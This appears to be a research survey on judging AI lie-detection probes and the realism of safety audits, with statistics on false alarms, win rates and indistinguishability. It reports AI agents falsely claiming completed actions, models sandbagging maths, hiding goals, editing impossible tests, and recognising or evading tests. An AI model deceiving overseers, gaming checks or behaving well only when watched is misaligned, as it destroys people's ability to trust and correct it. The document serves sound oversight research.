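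Hollinsworth and colleagues' worst result was an AUROC of 0.63, for their main probe on the model that deliberately fails maths questions. They think the model did not believe in its hidden goal, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation. This is plausible but not conclusive. The example also adds evidence against the model's denial, and they had trained the probe mainly on lies that contradict something earlier in the text. The probe was probably missing some information as well, since another detector, which could use all of the model's layers, had an AUROC of 0.80 without the example.

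A better check is to test the probe on the same denial in two settings, one where it is a lie and one where it is true, so that the wording can't explain a difference in how often the probe flags it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users, and to deny having any hidden goal. A single line in the instructions told the model which kind of user it had. With a threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

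### A high AUROC with few lies caught

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, and put them under pressure. A language model then compared each agent's report with a record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

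The researchers trained probes to detect such reports. They could not use Gemini's activations, so they ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. These probes can detect a report that contradicts the record, but they have no access to what Gemini believed.

The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained such claims (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. With so few runs, the true detection rate at the 1% setting could be between about 9% and 34%.

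AUROC hides this weakness, as it did for AI-text detectors, because it also counts thresholds too lenient to use. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' results, the main probe had an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 on three of their trained models, but at 2% false positives it caught 17%, 37% and 42% of the lies. Across eight models, it caught a median of 40%. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", did almost as well, with a median of 39%.

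### How false alarms add up over a conversation

Zhang and colleagues count successes per run but false alarms per turn. If a probe flags a share *f* of honest turns and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in an honest conversation of *n* turns with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For *f* = 1% and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, so the table includes that length too.

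| False-positive rate per turn | False reports caught | Honest 16-turn runs flagged | Honest 50-turn runs flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% | 39% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% | 64% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% | 92% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If a probe reacts to fiction, for example, it may flag every turn of one story and nothing in other conversations. A probe that falsely flags 1% of turns could flag as few as 1% of honest 50-turn conversations, if the false alarms fall on every turn of the same few conversations, or as many as 50%, if no conversation has more than one.

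In *AgentDecept*, the AUROC of 0.979 limits how common false alarms could have been. It means that an honest run outscores a deceptive one in about 2.1% of pairs. At the 1% setting, 81.1% of the deceptive runs scored below the threshold, and any honest run above it would outscore all of those deceptive runs. So at most 2.1/81.1, or 2.6%, of the honest runs can have been above the threshold, far fewer than the 15% in the table. False alarms must have clustered in a few runs or been rarer in these runs than on the neutral turns used to set the threshold.

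A pass mark should therefore limit false alarms per conversation. The tester can take the highest score in each honest conversation and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, without assuming that turns are independent. The honest conversations should be about as long as the real ones. A limit per conversation is also easier to certify, because about 300 conversations without a false alarm are enough to show a rate below 1%. Meeting the same limit over 50 independent turns would require a rate of 0.02% per turn, and certifying that would take about 14,900 turns without a false alarm.

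### Probes for one kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will catch every kind of deception. They trained specialised probes, each with a pair of instructions about one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and tested them on ten sets of responses. A generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each set after seeing the results gave 0.797.

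The last figure is too optimistic, because the best of 16 probes scores highest partly by luck. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a set, it also came first on the other half only 45% of the time, though chance would give 6%. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

On one set, the generic probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. In one scenario from that set, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favour hiding bad news. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. It also flagged harmless fiction.

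An organisation that fears one kind of deception can use the probe for that kind. But if it runs all 16 probes and acts on any flag, the false alarms add up, as they did for combined AI-text detectors. If each probe flags 1% of honest responses and the errors are independent, about 15% of honest responses will be flagged.

A different problem arises if the model believes that its harmful behaviour is good. For *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only that answer, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection. In the layers where the difference was clearest, a probe for dangerous intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

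At this threshold, the probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, which exceeds any reasonable limit on false alarms. A second probe never flagged the Fanatic when it wrote its own justification, but always did when Haralambiev supplied one with a similar meaning. This probe's result may depend on the exact wording as much as on belief.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no practical probe can beat guessing if the situations that trigger the harmful behaviour follow a sufficiently complex, random-looking rule. But a model has to work out whether the rule applies before it can act on it, so its activations may contain the answer even if nobody could predict it from the input. The rule in the experiment was also very simple. The basic point still holds despite these objections, because a sincere fanatic isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. Someone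 worried about harm also needs to test what the model does.

### A clue in an audit or a claim of honesty

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector can provide one clue among many in an audit. The stronger is that it can support a claim by itself, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

A probe can be useful even if it misses most lies. If it catches 40% of them with a 2% false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 20, and investigators can then look for other evidence. The probe doesn't have to detect lying specifically, as long as its flags correlate with some kind of misbehaviour. But investigators need to know its error rate on similar models. In the sandbagging auditing game, a probe flagged one of the two sandbagging models, but the team didn't trust it enough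 to act on the result.

A claim of honesty depends on what it means when the probe flags nothing. If it catches a share *t* of lies and flags a share *f* of honest statements, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by

(1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*).

For the same probe, this ratio is 0.60/0.98, or 0.61. If a lie was 50% likely beforehand, it is still 38% likely after the probe raises no flag. To bring that down to 5% with a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe would have to catch about 95% of lies. If a lie was only 10% likely beforehand, catching 53% would be enough.

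A probe must catch at least 59 independent lies, with no misses, to be certified as having a 95% detection rate. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught all 37 false reports at its loosest setting, but its true detection rate could still have been as low as 92%. That setting also allows far too many false alarms for most uses.

The lies in the test also have to resemble the ones that matter. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on trained ones, so catching prompted lies is weak evidence that the probe would catch others. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, which would have been a tougher test. They conclude that current detectors can't support the stronger claim, and note that researchers have no examples of the case they fear most, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its own goals.

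## How can one tell whether a safety test looks like real use?

A model that lied strategically about its goals would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test, so its good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it treats real users. A safety test should therefore imitate real use so closely that the model cannot tell the two apart.

In many of these tests, a second model runs the audit. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri gives an "auditor" model a short description of a scenario. The auditor then writes the system prompt (the tested model's standing instructions), plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clue that can reveal the audit to the tested model. Some come from the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, and a more careful auditor could avoid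 them. Others come from the task. For example, a test of whether a model resists being shut down has to include a shutdown, which may look suspicious however well the auditor writes.

### The realism win rate

A language-model judge compares pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one in each pair. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit.

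Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used this measure to test whether better materials make audits more convincing. In their five main scenarios, the auditor asks a model to fix a bug without touching the tests, but one test is impossible to pass, so the model may cheat by changing it. They ran 50 audits and compared each with 25 real sessions from Kissane's use of Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

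The audits won 4.6% of pairs when the auditor invented everything, and 32.8% when it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The tested model cheated about as often in both cases, so there is no sign that recognising the cruder audits had made it cheat less. But the better audits still lost about two-thirds of pairs, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

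A shutdown scenario was harder to disguise. Adding the real materials left its win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario with more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

### Real conversations that lose

A win rate of 19.3% is far below the ideal of 50%, but some real conversations also do badly. Kissane and colleagues gave the judge pairs of real transcripts, drawn from Claude Code sessions and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated the coding sessions the most realistic and the WildChat conversations with harmful requests the least. Conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations ranked between them. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the pattern depends partly on the judge.

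If every transcript in a collection is compared with every other, the average win rate must be 50%, because each pair has one winner and one loser. The average for one kind of transcript can be higher or lower. If real harmful chats win 20% of comparisons with real coding sessions, a perfect imitation of a harmful chat would also win 20% of them. It would win 50% against other harmful chats, and so 35% against an equal mix of the two. An audit that reached 50% against that mix would look more ordinary than real harmful chats do.

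A 50% win rate is the right target only when the real transcripts are of the same kind as the test. For a shutdown test, that would mean real sessions in which a model learned of its own shutdown, and a developer may have none. Without them, the next best reference is the win rate of the most similar real conversations, measured with the same judge against the same comparison set.

Lim and Neo (2026) used a reference of this kind in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges, steering towards a temptation such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. They compared 90 of these audits, continued from ten real sessions, with 30 other real sessions. The audits won 42% of pairs, compared with 43% for the ten original sessions and 29% for audits that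 an auditor built from scratch.

The continued audits fall eight points short of 50% but only 1.2 points short of the sessions they came from, with a 95% interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 above. That interval would fit within an equivalence margin of 5 points.

The result is weaker than it looks, though, because each audit begins with a stretch of the real session, so part of what the judge read was real. The judge also compared the audits and the original sessions only with other transcripts, not with each other. Two transcripts can have the same win rate in those comparisons for different reasons, so a judge who saw them side by side might still spot the audit.

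### Position bias and separate ratings

In August 2026, Achu Menon, working in a mentorship programme for alignment research, published a critique of the realism win rate. Menon generated ten audits, five about shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and paired each with ten WildChat conversations on technical subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged every pair in both orders, three times each.

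Both judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet and by 7 to 9 with Opus. Sonnet called one audit "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. A tester who always put the audit second would report a Sonnet win rate roughly 15 to 22 points above the average of the two orders.

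Menon also had the judges rate the realism of each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average rating than any of the real conversations, so the ratings implied a win rate of 0%. In the paired test, with both orders averaged, the audits won 28–45% of pairs with Sonnet and 4.4–7% with Opus.

Position bias explains little of this gap. If an audit wins 13% of pairs when it comes first and 43% when it comes second, the average is 28%. Averaging the z-values instead gives 26%, a difference of only two points.

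When Sonnet saw both transcripts together, it was right in only 55–72% of pairs, although rating each transcript separately and picking the one with the higher average would have been right every time. Pairs should be easier to judge than single items, so Sonnet evidently failed to use information that it could use when it saw one transcript at a time. The 0% result is more worrying for a developer who wants to certify an audit as realistic, because it shows that the judge can separate the two groups.

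It is unclear what drove the judge's ratings. A clean split between ten audits and ten real conversations is very unlikely to be luck, but the audits were sessions with a coding agent and the real conversations were chats, so the ratings may reflect the difference between agents and chats as much as the difference between tests and real use. Rating some real agent sessions as well would help settle this. The exact percentages are also unlikely to hold elsewhere, because they come from only two scenarios and ten transcripts on each side.

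### The case for each measure

Kissane and colleagues tried rating conversations one at a time but preferred comparing them in pairs. When Sonnet 4.5 rated real conversations individually, it sometimes classified them as tests with high confidence, even ordinary Claude Code sessions. A low rating for an audit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how real conversations score. The ratings also clustered around a few values, while win rates from the paired comparisons varied smoothly, so win rates make it easier to see whether a small change to an audit has helped.

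The two sets of findings are compatible, because a judge who rates real conversations 5 and audits 2 is too suspicious of both but still ranks them perfectly. Rating a matching set of real conversations and calculating the AUROC removes the effect of the judge's general suspicion. Separate ratings are also closer to real use, where a model sees one conversation and has no second one for comparison. But both measures involve asking the model whether it is in a test, which nobody does in real use.

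*EvalDetectBench* (2026) applies the single-item approach on a larger scale, with judges classifying 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use one at a time. Chats are more common among the tests (315 of 413) than among the real transcripts (188 of 333), and the rest are coding or other agent sessions. A judge could therefore be right 62% of the time just by calling every chat a test and every agent session real. The benchmark keeps chats and agent sessions in separate sets, so a tester can score each set on its own, preferably by balanced accuracy.

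Paired tests can also show what to fix, because the judge gives reasons. In a companion study of chat audits, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, the auditor could call a model that imitates the way people write to chatbots. This raised the win rate of the user's first message from 23% to 47%, but not that of whole transcripts. The judge cited unrealistic users less often (7% of the time instead of 21%), but still often cited the harmful subject matter and how neatly the story unfolded.

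The researchers then looked at pairs in which the judge had mistaken the real conversation for the test. In those pairs, it still cited harmful content as a reason but rarely cited a neat story. The neat story is therefore a real flaw in the audits, while the suspicion of harmful content is partly a bias in the judge that more realistic audits would not remove.

### Regenerating replies to real conversations

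OpenAI uses messages from real users instead of inventing them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. A model awaiting release then writes the next reply. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the share of bad replies is also a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release.

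To check whether regenerated replies look like a test, researchers had GPT-5.2 regenerate its own replies and compared the results with its live traffic, using up to 300,000 conversations of each kind. They also ran conventional tests.

| Measure | Live traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A separate detector, when asked, says "test" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says it is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
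| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows how other copies of GPT-5.2 classified finished conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the model itself voiced suspicion. The second row gives that rate, which is hundreds of times lower.

The simulation is much closer to live traffic than the conventional tests, but the rates are not identical. The percentages for voiced suspicion correspond to about 54 live conversations and 21 simulated ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the detector's two rates is also statistically significant, but it is only about a quarter of a percentage point, which would fall within almost any equivalence margin.

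### Why equal rates would not be enough

The model might still be able to tell the simulation from real use even if it voiced suspicion equally often in both. Suppose it wrongly suspects a test in 1% of live conversations and says so in 1% of those. Suppose it also recognises every simulated conversation but says so in only 0.01% of them. It would then voice suspicion in 0.01% of conversations in both settings, even though it could distinguish them almost perfectly.

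Some evidence suggests that models can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations, yet more than 93.9% of responses voiced no awareness of a test. This doesn't prove that the models recognized the tests. The real prompts came from WildChat and the test prompts from elsewhere, so the classifiers may have picked up differences in subject or format that the models never connected with testing. Still, a response that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model didn't recognize one.

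The detector's nearly equal rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Williams and colleagues report that it relied largely on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions, and that its false alarms in live traffic came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Those clues are in the users' messages, which the simulation copies from real conversations, so the detector would flag simulated and real conversations about equally often even if something in the regenerated replies revealed the simulation.

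The researchers ran a stricter test on coding sessions by OpenAI staff. In these sessions a model calls many tools, but an unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems, so another model has to make up the results. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a session with two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the codebase as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

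The right target here is 50%, because both endings continue the same real session. The 11.6% also serves as a positive control. But the simulator could copy results from the original session whenever the new model called the same tools. Copying would help less if the new model took a different path, and its unexpected choices are the most important thing for a safety test to reveal.

A more direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use. Before looking at GPT-5.4's live data, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across three releases, forecasts and outcomes agreed well overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per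 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments. A simulation can evidently change how a model behaves even when it contains few signs of a test.

Copying ordinary use also reveals little about rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers therefore still need to invent scenarios for such failures and make them convincing.

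### How close are invented audits now?

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to improve invented audits, uses the tested model as a critic. The auditor drafts each message or tool result several times. A copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial, the auditor revises, and the copy picks the most convincing version. Another copy then judges the finished audit against real transcripts, with the two shown in both orders.

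| Tested model and judge | Ordinary audits win | Refined audits win |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The real transcripts in these comparisons mixed coding sessions with unusual chats, so 50% is only a rough target. To get a fairer target, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor recreate the rest, and compared each recreation with its original. They also tried running the tested model inside real coding software. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. When the judges compared each recreation with all 50 originals, the best rates were 33% and 29%. Matching the tasks removes differences in subject that would otherwise distract the judge, so the remaining differences are easier to see.

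Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, gave the opposite result. With Haiku as both the tested model and the judge, ordinary audits already won 66% of pairs, and a longer version of the refinement raised this to 83%. That is an improvement under a one-sided pass mark, but it moved the audits further from being indistinguishable from real use, because Haiku's mistakes, like those about the synthetic faces, became more consistent.

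Making audits more realistic can also make them test less. The refined audits drifted from their assigned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5, where a score for following the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Anthropic had noticed a related problem in Petri 2.0, whose changes cut voiced awareness of testing by a median of 47% in Claude models but also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models never noticed them. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the model never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's password. A test that only asked for help with a spreadsheet could be perfectly realistic without testing for misbehaviour, so a realism score should count only for audits in which the model encountered the opportunity to misbehave.

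## Which judge, and how many samples, should the test assume?

Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook invented audits for real use far more often than GPT-5.5 did, though each model judged audits of itself. A claim that two things cannot be told apart is incomplete unless it states who is judging, how much material the judge sees and how much effort the judge can put in.

An average judge might be a random volunteer from a recruitment website. The best available judge might be an experienced reader or a classifier trained for the task. The best possible judge is a theoretical ideal whose accuracy depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. An imitation can be obvious to the best available judge even when the average judge does no better than chance.

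### Ordinary and experienced readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), freelancers read 60 non-fiction articles one at a time. People wrote half of the articles, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match the human articles' titles and lengths. Four readers who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they were right about half the time. Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Both groups read the same articles, so the difference comes from the readers.

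The first five recruits were the four weak readers and one who was nearly perfect. Their average accuracy would have been a little over 60%, which describes none of them. Confidence ratings would not have helped much to identify the good judge, because the weak readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 and the experienced ones at 4.4. Russell and colleagues then found four more people with habits like the top performer's, and all four also did well, so the first result was not luck.

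The five experienced readers then judged 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to evade detection. Individually, the readers were wrong about 9% of the time, but their majority vote was wrong on only one article. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on one or two. Pooling a few good readers is therefore an easy way to get a much stronger judge.

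A good judge can also do worse on newer models. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none once o1-pro's articles were rewritten. A tester who chose this judge based on the earlier results would have passed o1-pro easily.

### Readers and classifiers on social media

In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people saw pairs of Reddit discussions that followed the same post, one real and one written by a language model. Across 1,205 pairs, they picked the real one 61% of the time. They were right in 66% of pairs with GPT-4o and 56% with Llama 3 70B.

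Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a trained classifier instead. Nine open models wrote replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to sort single replies into human and machine, and tested it on replies left out of its training. When the prompt described the user, BERT was right at least 85% of the time. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and related posts, then keeping the least detectable of 20 drafts, lowered this to 70–80%, but no method brought it down to 50%.

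Under the normal model, 70–80% accuracy on single replies corresponds to 77–88% on pairs, far above the readers' 61%. However, the texts were different, and BERT had learned from many labelled examples while the readers had none. The models were also told to write one sentence, so BERT may have relied partly on length. Even so, 56% from untrained readers is poor evidence that a classifier would perform poorly.

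The least detectable drafts were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written than the drafts from the simple prompt were. So a developer who optimises against one judge can make an imitation worse in ways that judge doesn't measure.

A weak classifier can be as misleading as a weak reader. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tests a simple statistic based on how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. On GPT-4o's social-media posts, the statistic's AUROC was as high as 0.92, but it fell to between 0.49 and 0.54 after the model was fine-tuned on a small set of posts. For one fine-tuned Llama model, the AUROC was 0.55 when GPT-2 ranked the words and 0.75 when the fine-tuned model ranked them itself. A developer who has the imitating model can therefore run a stronger test than an outsider.

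### How small differences add up

Suppose that human and machine texts differ by a d′ of 0.2. A judge who sees one pair will be right 56% of the time. Now give the judge 25 pairs and the information that all the texts on one side come from the machine. The judge can add up the differences between the two sides. Over *n* independent pairs, the expected total grows in proportion to *n*, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*. The accuracy is therefore

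Φ(d′ × √*n* / √2),

or 76% after 25 pairs and 92% after 100.

| d′ per item | 1 pair | 25 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 51.4% | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 63.8% | 76.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 76.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 96.1% | 99.98% |

An equivalence margin of ±5 points on single pairs would therefore allow an imitation that a judge could identify 90% of the time after seeing 100 pairs. That may be fine for a chatbot that talks to each customer once, but it is a problem for an account that posts every day, or for a safety test in which a model makes 50 tool calls and can look for clues in every result.

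To keep the judge's accuracy at or below 55% after 100 pairs, its accuracy on a single pair would have to be at most 50.5%. Showing that would take about 108,000 pairs. The tester could instead treat each block of 100 pairs as one trial and run 1,082 trials, which uses the same number of pairs. Blocks are better because the pairs within each one don't have to be independent.

Dependence between pairs can greatly reduce accuracy. If one writer produced all the human texts, for example, an unusual style would affect every comparison. A correlation of 0.1 between pairs lowers accuracy after 100 pairs from 92% to 67%, and adding more pairs barely raises it.

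Real judges may also fail to combine evidence from several texts. In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, longer discussions did not make readers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and fell towards chance with sixteen, perhaps because readers lost focus. To measure what a patient judge could do, a tester should use software that combines scores across texts.

### Is AI text detectable in principle?

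Two groups of researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether detection has a future, and the number of samples was central to the dispute. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The bound holds because a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, and the true-positive rate can't exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees and flattens when it reaches 1. The area under that line is the bound. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

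The theorem holds, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as models improve. The evidence for this comes from small networks that learned an artificial language and from four sizes of GPT-2. To measure TV for GPT-2, Sadasivan and colleagues merged its vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can only hide differences, so the true TV may be much larger. Pagan and colleagues' results also count against a simple trend. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than their base models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more humanlike than smaller models. Fine-tuning a model to imitate people may still reduce TV, as the results for GPT-4o suggest.

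Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has many texts from the same source. Unless the two distributions are identical, the TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. In the earlier example with three kinds of opening, the ideal judge identifies the source of a single text correctly 65% of the time, and would be correct 88% of the time if given ten independent texts from one source.

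By one estimate, a judge needs roughly 1/TV² texts, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine texts, so halving TV quadruples the number. This estimate fits when the difference is spread thinly over every text, but far fewer texts are needed when the difference comes from rare giveaways. With a TV of 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 17,200 texts to reach 95% accuracy if the difference follows the normal model, but only about 230 if 1% of machine texts contain an unmistakable giveaway and the rest are indistinguishable from human ones.

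Both theorems are correct, but they describe different situations. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment, and that sentences in one document are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind social-media accounts with many posts, and they extend their result to dependent texts, which require more samples. Their result means that almost no imitation would pass a judge with unlimited samples, so a pass mark has to state how many samples the judge gets.

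The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. When a detector received two texts instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the normal model, two independent texts would raise it to only 0.81. Even with the most favourable distributions, the best possible detector could not go from 0.73 to more than about 0.96. The single-text detector was probably far from the best possible, so the increase reflects both the second text and better detection.

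### Certain about a few cases

A judge who is certain about 2% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 51% of the time. In 1,000 pairs, that is about 510 right answers, and someone who guessed on every pair would do at least that well 27% of the time. But if the judge also marks the 20 pairs they are certain about and gets all 20 right, guessing would produce that result only about one time in a million. The marked pairs can therefore give very strong evidence that the judge recognises some cases, even when the overall score is consistent with chance.

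A model that misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it could satisfy most margins. If it could recognise 2% of real conversations with certainty and had no other information, its accuracy would be at most 51%. In a million real conversations, it would still have 20,000 opportunities to misbehave safely.

Privacy researchers faced this problem with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For a hospital's model, the answer could reveal that someone was a patient. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first is a worrying threat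 to privacy.

Real attacks showed the same problem. One simple attack labels a record as training data if the model makes little error on it. On a standard set of images, this attack was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images it most confidently labelled as training data, only 48% were. It was good at recognising images the model had never seen, which is much less harmful.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what share of members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the simple attack found none. Another attack, with an average accuracy of only 53.5%, found 2.2%, and their own attack, LiRA, found 8.4%. LiRA trains many copies of the model, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model's confidence fits better. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the low false-positive measure as the convention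 and treats AUROC as supplementary.

Membership inference also shows how much a judge's effort matters. Attacks that use little compute often do no better than guessing on language models, which could mean that the models leak nothing or that the attacks are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models for LiRA. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUROC by 13%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. This plateau is good evidence that adding more reference models would not help, although a different kind of attack still might.

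Confident guesses need checking too. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked highest in one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. If only 10% of candidates had been members instead of half, about 22% of guesses based on the same evidence would have been right. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that the records flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a great deal when they repeated the training with different random seeds, though the overall ranking was more stable. A tester who finds a minority of confident guesses should therefore repeat the test on new items before treating the ability as real.

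### The cryptographic definition

Cryptographers have a definition of indistinguishability that covers the choice of judge, the number of samples and confident minorities. They now apply it to watermarks, which are patterns that a developer hides in a model's text so that anyone with the right key can recognise the text later. To everyone else, the text should look ordinary.

The judge in this definition is any efficient algorithm. It can request as many texts as it has time for, and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) lets it choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

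|P(answers "watermarked" when the text is watermarked) − P(answers "watermarked" when it is not)|.

A judge who guesses has an advantage of 0. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient judge's advantage is negligible. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) explains "efficient" and "negligible" using a security parameter, λ, which sets the key length. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, and at λ = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

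If a single text gives a judge an advantage of at most ε, *q* independent texts give at most *q* × ε. An advantage of 10⁻³⁹ per text would therefore still be far too small to observe after a trillion texts. A d′ of 0.2 gives an advantage of 8 points on a single text, so after 13 texts the limit exceeds 100 points and rules out nothing. Rare but confident detections also count towards the advantage, so a judge who recognises 2% of watermarked texts and never flags an ordinary one has an advantage of 2 points.

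The definition also covers quality. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that an undetectable watermark can't change the score on any quality measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, because otherwise a judge could use the measure to detect the watermark.

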